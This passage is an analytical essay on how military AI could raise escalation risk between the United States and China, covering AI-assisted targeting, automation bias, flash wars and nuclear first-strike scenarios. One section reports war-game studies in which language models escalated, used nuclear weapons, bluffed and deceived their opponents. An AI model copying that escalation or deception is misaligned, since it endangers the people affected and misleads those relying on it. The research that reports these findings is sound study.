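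CSIS calls 1,000 targets a day ten times what was possible before Maven, but software was only part of the reason. Caine said the attack followed months and in some cases years of planning against these targets. The United States had also spent a month moving hundreds of aircraft into the region. The American total reached 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, so the first day's pace came partly from a list prepared in advance.

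The opening attack is some evidence that fast targeting increases first-strike advantage. Iran reportedly fired about 170 ballistic missiles on the first day, and the Institute for the Study of War judged this retaliation much weaker than Iran's in the June 2025 war. In Ellsberg's terms, a country that can hit more targets before the enemy responds has a higher F, and its enemy has a lower S, so both have lower thresholds for attacking. China would be much harder to surprise this way, since Iran's air defences had not recovered from the 2025 war and China has many more missiles and places to put them.

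Speed did not win the war either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months later. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. Leaders who make that mistake in a crisis over Taiwan might overestimate what a first strike would achieve.

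### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian sources gave totals of up to 175.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that it had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military when planners fed it into Maven in 2026, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

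Before the war, Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine.

People disagree about how much the software contributed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans for giving Maven old data. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Maven's early work, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence,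 according to The Decoder.

These accounts can be reconciled. The target didn't originate with Maven, and an analyst had spotted the changes years earlier. But the software helped planners work faster than they could check targets, and some of them thought it was checking them automatically. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and it has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so outsiders don't know how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

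### Less time to check

Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten mistakes, and each check catches 80 percent of the mistakes that reach it. One check leaves two mistakes on average, while three checks leave 0.08. A military that only has time for one check will attack 25 times as many wrong targets as one with time for three. This assumes the checks are independent, but three officers who consulted the same old database would all have missed the school in Minab.

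The American planners were rushed because their government had demanded a large opening attack, but a crew that believes it is under attack has far less time. In the Red Sea in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American fighter jets for threats and fired a missile at each within about a minute, hitting one. A legal officer gave the first clear warning from outside the ship after noticing that the display marked one of the supposed missiles as friendly, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The account doesn't mention AI, but it shows how useful a second person with a different view can be, and how little time that person may have.

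If the jets had been Chinese, Beijing would also have had little time to decide whether the shots were a mistake or the start of a war, and Schelling's spiral could have begun. Nuclear launch decisions would be the most dangerous case, but a mistake with conventional weapons could start the fighting.

### Approving by habit

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking properly for evidence against it. A person with the power to reject any recommendation may hardly ever use it. If ten officers split 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift, each officer would have about seven minutes per target. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House worries that approval could become "a mere formality".

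Automation bias is older than modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

The closest example involving China is from the spring of 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation, that an analyst in the American special operations forces gave a chatbot secret intercepts and public information about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials rechecked the evidence, according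 to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

One of CNN's four unnamed sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, because boarding a merchant ship need not lead to fighting. The mistake was still serious, and people caught it only in a late check. They had time because the target was a slow ship far from any battle with China. Analysts would have had less time if the chatbot had misidentified a missile launcher opposite Taiwan. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was already putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster.

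Training might reduce automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were ordinary adults, and no lives depended on their answers. Still, the result is a reason for the Pentagon to worry, because many of the staff receiving its new AI tools will know only a little about them.

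### Could machines start a "flash war"?

The fear of a "flash war" is that automated weapons will react to each other and escalate a clash before people can intervene. Suppose a Chinese drone flies close to an American drone boat near Taiwan. The boat's software classifies this as an attack and jams the drone's radio. The Chinese software is programmed to treat jamming as the start of an attack, so it sends other drones to destroy the boat. A nearby American ship detects them and fires automatically. The machines have started a battle by following their instructions, without any person deciding to start one.

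The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within the hour. American regulators found that one investment firm had used an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

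The crash is in some ways too reassuring a comparison for war. The exchanges could halt all the traders at once, and they later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No authority can pause American and Chinese weapons together, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

The comparison with automated trading is too alarming in other ways. Trading programs trade with each other all day through the same market, and placing an order costs almost nothing. Weapons have to fly or sail to their targets, they run out, and most still can't fire without a person's permission. Software could start a skirmish in seconds, but a large war would still require more forces and orders from commanders. Cyberattacks and jamming are closer to trading because they happen at the speed of electronics.

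The most plausible flash war is therefore a small clash between drones. Leaders could still stop it, but they might have to do so without knowing whether the other side's first shot was deliberate. Rules that made drones withdraw when a situation was unclear would help, but each military would worry that its enemy could exploit them to force its drones back.

### What the two countries' rules require

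Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires these weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. It doesn't require a human to approve every attack, although people often think it does.

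The directive also requires realistic testing. Weapons must be able to end an attack or request an operator's input if they cannot stay within the limits their commander set. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or very large attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The 2023 revision kept this basic approach, added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to help with reviews. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days.

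These rules would have done little to prevent the strike on Minab. They govern weapons that select targets, while Maven recommends targets to people, who then order strikes with ordinary missiles. A military can obey the directive and still give its officers too many recommendations to check.

Companies can set their own limits. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, according to CSIS. Other companies have since agreed to supply AI for classified networks, so one supplier's limit may not last.

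In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed banning weapons it called unacceptable and regulating those it called acceptable. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without any human involvement throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to do things its makers did not expect. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must follow the laws of war and stay under human control, which includes the ability to suspend it at any time.

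If a weapon has to meet all five conditions to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost no weapon that an army would want. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would be allowed. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

The two positions are closer in practice than they look. Both allow a weapon to choose its own targets if people have some control over it, and the two presidents' recent statements on human control don't require more than that. Neither position specifies how many seconds a person must have to decide.

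### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they make the decisions. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues. They had a model play the leaders of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could choose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

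All five models sometimes escalated, even when the game began in peace, and the timing was hard to predict. They tended to build up their arms, and a few used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be helpful and safe, which once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." That version is a poor guide to what a military would buy, and all five models are now obsolete.

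Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested later models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose what to announce and what to do, so it could bluff. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

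At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever surrendered or made a real concession. They also deceived each other and reasoned at length about what the opponent believed, so they were not simply reckless.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time when there was no deadline, but it became much more aggressive and won three-quarters of the games when it knew that time was running out. This resembles the fear that drives preemptive strikes, because waiting looks worse when the chance to act is about to disappear. However, the deadline was a fixed number of turns, so the result shows the effect of limited opportunities to act, not of how fast a computer makes decisions.

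Neither experiment can show how likely a real war is. The models had only the information the researchers gave them, nobody could die, and a game about a nuclear crisis may lead a model to imitate stories about nuclear crises from its training data. Small changes in the instructions can also change the results. Twenty-one games between three models are too few to estimate how often a model would choose nuclear war, and no government has announced plans to let a language model make that choice.

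Comparing AI models with people in the same war game helps show which behaviour is peculiar to the models. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive, and their behaviour depended on how the researchers set up the simulation. An officer who asked a model for advice in a crisis might therefore get a sensible or a dangerous answer depending on how the question was put. A simulation can reveal that weakness before a military relies on the model, even if it can't predict what would happen in a war.

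### How AI could calm a crisis

Faster analysis can give people more time to think. If missiles need 15 minutes to reach an air base and analysts take ten to confirm the attack, the commander has five minutes to respond. Software that confirms it in one minute would leave the commander 14. In the war with Iran, AI cut the time needed to warn some American aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Leaders' orders and plans, rather than the software, determine whether they would use the extra time to think or to attack earlier.

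AI could also catch human errors. A program that compared target lists with recent satellite images might have detected the football pitch in Minab, and software might have alerted the Gettysburg's crew that the jets were friendly. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. The software would also have to be reliable. According to Military Times, Pentagon data show that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time, and a Ukrainian drone maker said automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

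There is better evidence that losing a machine causes less anger than losing a person. In April 2001, an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In December 2016, the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The crisis was much smaller, and China returned the drone five days later. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

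In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg reported that players in his wargames retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. But governments may take more risks with drones because no pilot can die. If China and the United States each sent hundreds of drones into the Taiwan Strait, collisions and shootdowns would become more common, though each would be less serious. The restraint seen in the wargames would also disappear if the drones were watching for an invasion, because shooting them down might look like the start of one.

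## Could AI make a disarming nuclear strike possible?

AI could help the United States destroy more of China's nuclear weapons in a first strike, but it probably couldn't make anyone sure of destroying them all. The fear of such a strike is still dangerous, because Chinese leaders who believed one was coming might respond to a false alarm or use their weapons before they lost them.

### Why Beijing has more to fear than Washington

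Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the United States had about 3,700 usable nuclear warheads in January 2026 and China about 620. The gap in readiness was wider, with about 1,770 American warheads on missiles or at air bases, compared with perhaps 34 Chinese ones. China stores the rest separately from the missiles that would carry them. The United States had about 970 warheads on submarines that China would struggle to find, so China couldn't hope to disarm the United States.

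China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", a policy it reaffirmed in November 2025. The United States has made no such promise. A country that has ruled out striking first depends entirely on the weapons that would survive an attack, so better American sensors and missile defences are especially worrying for China.

China's nuclear arsenal is growing quickly. The Pentagon estimated its warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. That would be only about a quarter of the American stockpile, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks Beijing expanded its arsenal mostly to correct an impression of weakness that it believed was making the United States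 more assertive, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. Fear of a disarming strike may therefore not be the main reason for the growth.

The biggest change is in China's northern deserts, where *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 320 new missile silos in three fields. It counts another 30 in mountains further east. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though crews could have loaded missiles between pictures.

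Empty silos help China because an attacker that couldn't tell which silos held missiles would have to hit all 350. At two warheads each, that would take 700 warheads, about half of those the United States has on ballistic missiles. But silos can't move. If each American warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo, two would leave each silo a 1 percent chance of survival, and only three or four would remain. A missile in a silo is therefore most likely to survive if China launches it before the attack arrives.

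### Is China preparing to launch on warning?

*Launch on warning* means launching nuclear missiles when sensors detect an attack, before it lands. China is working towards a version of this called "early warning counterstrike", according to the US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars can then confirm the attack. A missile from the American mainland takes about half an hour to reach China, so leaders might have 20 minutes or more to decide whether to launch. They might have less than ten for a missile launched from a submarine in the western Pacific.

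The PLA has also practised launching quickly. In December 2024, it fired several intercontinental missiles in rapid succession from a training centre. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot.

Kristensen and colleagues doubt that any of this proves a change of policy. It is unclear from the account of the 2021 exercise whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear, and launching quickly would also help a force that meant to fire only after the first explosions. No public evidence shows that China has put warheads on the missiles in its new silos. President Xi has removed so many rocket force commanders for corruption that he may not want to hand warheads to the military in peacetime. US intelligence found that some silo lids didn't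 work properly. China is clearly building the equipment for launch on warning but may not have decided to rely on it.

The United States and Russia have been able to launch on warning for decades, and this ability has brought them close to disaster. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning.

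China seems to be planning to check satellite warnings against radar, as the United States and Russia do, which should catch many such errors, and AI might catch more. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI's role in nuclear command is, for now, mostly support work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

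### What a first strike would have to achieve

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that nuclear weapons are becoming easier to destroy. Accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, and better sensors and faster data processing are making the weapons harder to hide. AI could speed up this second change.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues the opposite, that countermeasures would still work.

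A simple formula helps to judge between them. If a country has N launchers, then

survivors = N × (1 − found × destroyed)

where *found* is the share of launchers that the attacker locates and *destroyed* is the share of those that it then destroys. Suppose that a country has 200 launchers with one warhead each, and that the attacker finds 90 percent of them and destroys 90 percent of those it finds. That eliminates 81 percent of the force, so 38 launchers survive. If missile defences stop half of the warheads they fire, 19 arrive.

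| Launchers | Found | Destroyed, if found | Survive | Arrive, if defences stop half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 90% | 38 | 19 |
| 200 | 98% | 95% | 14 | 7 |
| 34 | 98% | 95% | 2 | 1 |

The last row uses the number of warheads China may have ready on a normal day. If what happens to one launcher doesn't affect the others, the attacker would have about a 30 percent chance of suffering no retaliation from this small force. The chance would be about one in 1,100 against 200 launchers, with equally good sensors and weapons.

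The actual odds of a successful disarming strike would depend on whether the attacker could also destroy the warheads in storage and whether many launchers shared a weakness. A single breakthrough in sensing could expose all the launchers, although a trick that fooled the attacker's software could save dozens of them.

A nuclear attack would probably follow a period of growing tension, or even conventional fighting, which would give China time to arm more missiles. But American satellites might detect the preparations, and analysts could mistake them for the start of a Chinese attack.

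### Finding mobile launchers

China carries some of its intercontinental missiles on large trucks. Radar satellites can image the trucks at night and through cloud. AI can search the images far faster than analysts, and it could combine them with intercepted radio signals or signs of the support vehicles that travel with a launcher. It could also find patterns in where crews park.

Finding a truck that carries missiles isn't enough, because it can drive away before it is hit. A truck that sets off at 60 kilometres an hour when an American missile takes off could be up to 30 kilometres away when the missile lands half an hour later. It could then be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, and one warhead would destroy trucks in only a small part of that area.

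The attacker would therefore have to watch the truck continuously and have weapons close by. A satellite in low orbit passes out of view within minutes, so continuous watching would require many satellites, or aircraft that could survive over China. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and investigators later couldn't confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any.

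Crews can also make the search harder by setting out decoys or moving when no satellite is overhead. The US Department of Defense thinks China is probably developing jammers to use against radar satellites. Commanders could also choose routes by tossing a coin, and Fearon points out that no AI could predict the result.

Tunnels are probably China's best protection against a disarming strike. Kristensen and colleagues consider it impossible to stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles, because some of its launchers are in tunnels spread across vast mountain areas. An attacker could try to block the entrances, but it would have to find them all first.

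### Tracking submarines

China has six submarines that carry nuclear missiles, with 12 missiles each. By one estimate, the first boats of this class were about 100 times as loud as the quietest American or Russian ones. In open water, sound weakens roughly with the square of distance, so an underwater microphone could pick up a submarine 100 times as loud from about ten times as far away and cover 100 times the area. The US Navy used microphones on the seabed to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War. AI could help track submarines by separating their faint, regular sounds from the noise of waves and merchant ships, or by steering underwater drones that follow them.

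Seawater limits how much AI can help find submarines. Light and radio waves don't travel far through it, so satellites can't watch a deep submarine directly, and a drone following one has trouble reporting its position. Software can analyze only the sounds that microphones pick up.

China can keep its submarines in waters guarded by its own ships and aircraft, but this limits what they can hit. Even the newer JL-3 missile can't reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, and it can reach only the northwest from the Bohai Sea, which is further north. The latest submarines are probably quieter than earlier ones, and the next class may be much quieter still, but it is behind schedule.

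For now, submarines add little to China's second-strike capability. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed the entire fleet in port, with four boats at their base on Hainan and two at a shipyard, so an attacker could have found them that day without AI.

### Missile defence and the Golden Dome

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. They are meant for a small attack from a country such as North Korea, and a full Chinese attack would overwhelm them. They might do better against the 14 missiles left over in the second row of the table, so they could still weaken China's ability to retaliate after a US first strike.

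President Trump's Golden Dome plan would go much further by adding interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles soon after launch. He put the cost at $175 billion when he announced the design in 2025, but SIPRI cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion.

AI could help assign orbiting interceptors to missiles in seconds, but it can't ensure that enough of them are close enough to reach the missiles. A missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes, and interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most would be too far away at any given moment. A panel of the American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that it would take about 16,000 interceptors to counter ten North Korean missiles launched together.

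Later in a missile's flight, the software would have to tell warheads from decoys. This is difficult because space has no air to slow the lighter decoys down.

China could respond by building more missiles or using gliders that change course in flight. In a Chinese test in 2021, a rocket carrying a glider travelled about 40,000 kilometres around the world. Such a weapon could approach the United States from an unexpected direction.

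Fearon adds that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences. A desperate government could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in peacetime. Such measures would restore its ability to retaliate, but the discovery of a hidden bomb could start a war.

### Breaking into command networks

An attacker wouldn't have to destroy missiles if it could stop the order to launch them. Rendall and colleagues call AI a potent tool for undermining cyber defences and see it as a new threat to military command. China may be particularly exposed because only its Central Military Commission, which Xi heads, can order a nuclear launch. Its forces must also go through several stages of alert before they can fire. If messages failed to get through at an early stage, some warheads might never reach their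 missiles.

Breaking into nuclear systems would be hard because militaries keep much of their equipment off outside networks. Hackers might need an insider or a way to tamper with the equipment before delivery. They also couldn't test the attack properly on the real system without risking discovery. The effect would probably be temporary and, as Fearon notes, the attacker would still have to destroy the missiles or overthrow the government before crews restored contact.

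China could isolate its networks more thoroughly, use printed codes and add separate ways to send orders. Two riskier options would be to let local commanders launch if they lost contact with Beijing and to let a machine give the order. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Such a system would make attacking the leadership less useful but increase the danger of an accidental launch.

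### Would a leader order the strike?

In the table's second row, seven warheads reach the United States even though the attack goes extraordinarily well. A single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a large city, so a president would need an overwhelming reason to order such an attack.

The only plausible reason for a US first strike is a belief that China was about to attack anyway. If China fired all 200 missiles first and defences stopped half, 100 warheads would arrive. In Ellsberg's model, if harm rose in proportion to the number of warheads, the president should strike once the chance of a Chinese attack passed 7 percent. But the first few warheads would probably do the most harm, because they could destroy the largest cities. If seven warheads did 80 percent as much harm as 100, the threshold would be 80 percent.

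The president would also have to trust the forecast of seven. Fearon argues that nobody could, because the plan would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people all working as intended. An AI system might predict a 99 percent chance of success, but nobody could fully test the plan without starting the war. Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon cites, argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer, and a defender can make it harder by adding decoys.

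Fearon is more persuasive about a completely disarming strike, but his conclusion applies to countries that have arranged their forces well. China has done so only partly, since its submarines are noisy and it keeps warheads in storage. Lieber and Press are more persuasive about the direction of change. Software that finds launchers could improve within months, while tunnels and quieter submarines take years to build. China could therefore go through periods when its forces were less safe than usual, and its leaders might not know by how much.

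### Mistaking a conventional war for a nuclear one

Fearon considers a planned first strike less likely than a nuclear war that starts because each side fears the other in a crisis. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear forces. The United States would find it hard to calm such fears, because proving that its AI can't find China's launchers would reveal a good deal about how it looks for them.

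A conventional war over Taiwan would make the fears worse because nuclear and conventional forces share missiles, bases or networks, which is called *entanglement*. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for these missiles. Some analysts think crews can swap the warheads even after loading a missile onto its truck, and at least one brigade reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions.

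The United States would want to destroy DF-26s early in such a war because they threaten Guam and American aircraft carriers. But China would also be losing launchers that can fire nuclear weapons, and the faster AI helped American forces find them, the more the attacks would look to Chinese leaders like the start of a disarming strike. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, although China's public no-first-use policy contains no such exception.

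American leaders could make the same mistake. A DF-26 flying toward Guam might carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and they wouldn't know which until it landed. The US Department of Defense also expects China to attack American satellites and command networks early in a war. Some satellites that serve conventional forces would also carry nuclear orders, so if China jammed them to protect an invasion fleet, it could look like preparation for a nuclear attack.

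Cyber intrusions are even easier to misread, because a program that copies messages from a command network may look the same as one designed to shut the network down. If China found such a program in peacetime, it would probably remove it and complain, but during a war its leaders might conclude they were about to lose control of their missiles.

China could reduce the risk by keeping its nuclear DF-26s at separate bases, which the United States could then avoid bombing in a conventional war. But this would show the United States which launchers to destroy in a nuclear first strike. Chinese leaders would probably accept that only if they were confident that enough of their other nuclear weapons would survive.

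## Would either country attack the other's AI programme?

Neither country is likely to bomb the other's data centres to stop it from building more powerful AI, because both have nuclear weapons and neither could be confident that the bombing would work. Secret sabotage, mostly by hackers, is much more likely. Both risks would rise if leaders became convinced that the first country to build AGI would dominate the other permanently.

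### The reason to act early

Such an attack would be preventive rather than preemptive, because the victim wouldn't be about to attack. The attacker would fear what its rival might do a few years later. The rival could promise not to exploit its AGI, but like Fearon's gunslingers, it couldn't bind itself to that promise.

The motive for an attack depends on how long the lead would last. If China expected to catch up within six months, it would have little reason to go to war over AGI. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) therefore separates temporary gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. AI that does AI research could be a self-reinforcing advantage, because the leader's AI would build better AI and widen the gap.

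Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, is more sceptical in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons, which could be unworkable if AGI cost more than other ways of doing the same jobs.

The United States has faced a similar choice about China before. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping. They had feared a nuclear-armed China for years but were more afraid of the consequences of an attack, and President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked one in September 1964. China tested its first bomb a month later.

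### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan for managing this fear is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because it would feel threatened by a superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it. They also argue that if both countries expected this, neither would try to get far ahead.

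The name MAIM copies "mutual assured destruction", the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The three men present MAIM partly as a description of the current situation, since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they call a rival on the verge of superintelligence a national security emergency.

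The sabotage could escalate in steps. A government would begin with espionage, to learn how far its rival had got. It could then use hackers or insiders to interfere secretly with the training of a new AI system, so that the system worked badly and its makers didn't know why. A more open cyberattack could shut down a data centre's cooling or power. Finally, the government could fire missiles at data centres or, as Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, at the energy supplies they need.

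Iran's nuclear programme went through most of these steps. Around 2009, a malicious program called Stuxnet, which experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and carried on, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites. This suggests that sabotage can delay a programme without ending it. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so bombing it was much less risky than a strike between the United States and China would be.

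### Why the threat might not work

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), by three RAND researchers, is an early critique of MAIM. Michael Mazarr later summarised and extended it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.

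An attacker might need to hit only a few targets if few data centres were large enough to train the most advanced AI. The effect would depend on how much spare computing power the rival had. Suppose it has 20 equally large data centres and an attack destroys 15. A training project that needed all 20 for three months would now take a year, but one that needed only five could move to the surviving sites and lose little time. Bombing would achieve even less after the training was over, because the rival could keep copies of the finished system elsewhere.

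The attacker would also have to know when to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about the point at which AI does AI research without people. But the share of research done by AI could rise gradually from 50 percent to 80 and then 95, without crossing a clear line, and a foreign government would have to estimate it from spies' reports. Mazarr doubts that such intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

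Waiting for better evidence would be risky too, because if the rival finished first, its new AI might be able to block any attack. Each government would therefore be tempted to act early, on weak evidence, while watching the other with what the RAND researchers call "an intensity verging on paranoia". The researchers fear the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

AI companies need better computer security to keep out thieves and terrorists, but it would also make less violent forms of sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that effective deterrence could prevent a race, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain. That would be much more dangerous than a contest between hackers.

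Supporters of MAIM can answer some of these objections. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments should make clear in advance which steps they would take, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks later wrote a response to critics with Adam Khoja. The best argument for the original plan is that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, so they might as well agree on some limits. This is persuasive for hacking, which both countries already do to each other, but weak for threatening missile strikes, because neither country makes such threats now and making them would create a new danger.

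Mazarr also thinks that the comparison between MAIM and Cold War deterrence is mistaken. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to attack first.

### When would an attack be most likely?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND identified the variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applied them to AGI in three scenarios. They concluded that war was unlikely. They also thought that a country that already had AGI would be more likely to attack to remain the only one with it than a country without AGI would be to attack to stop a rival from getting it first.

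This second conclusion may seem odd, since the country without AGI has more to fear. A simple calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how it could be true. Attacking makes sense if the harm a leader fears, multiplied by the chance that it will happen and the chance that an attack would prevent it, is greater than the expected harm from attacking. The numbers below are invented.

| Action | Harm feared | Chance of that harm | Chance attack prevents it | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
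|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing before either country has AGI | 100 | 50% | 50% | 25 | 40 |
| Cyber sabotage at the same stage | 100 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| Bombing by a country that already has AGI | 50 | 80% | 50% | 20 | 15 |

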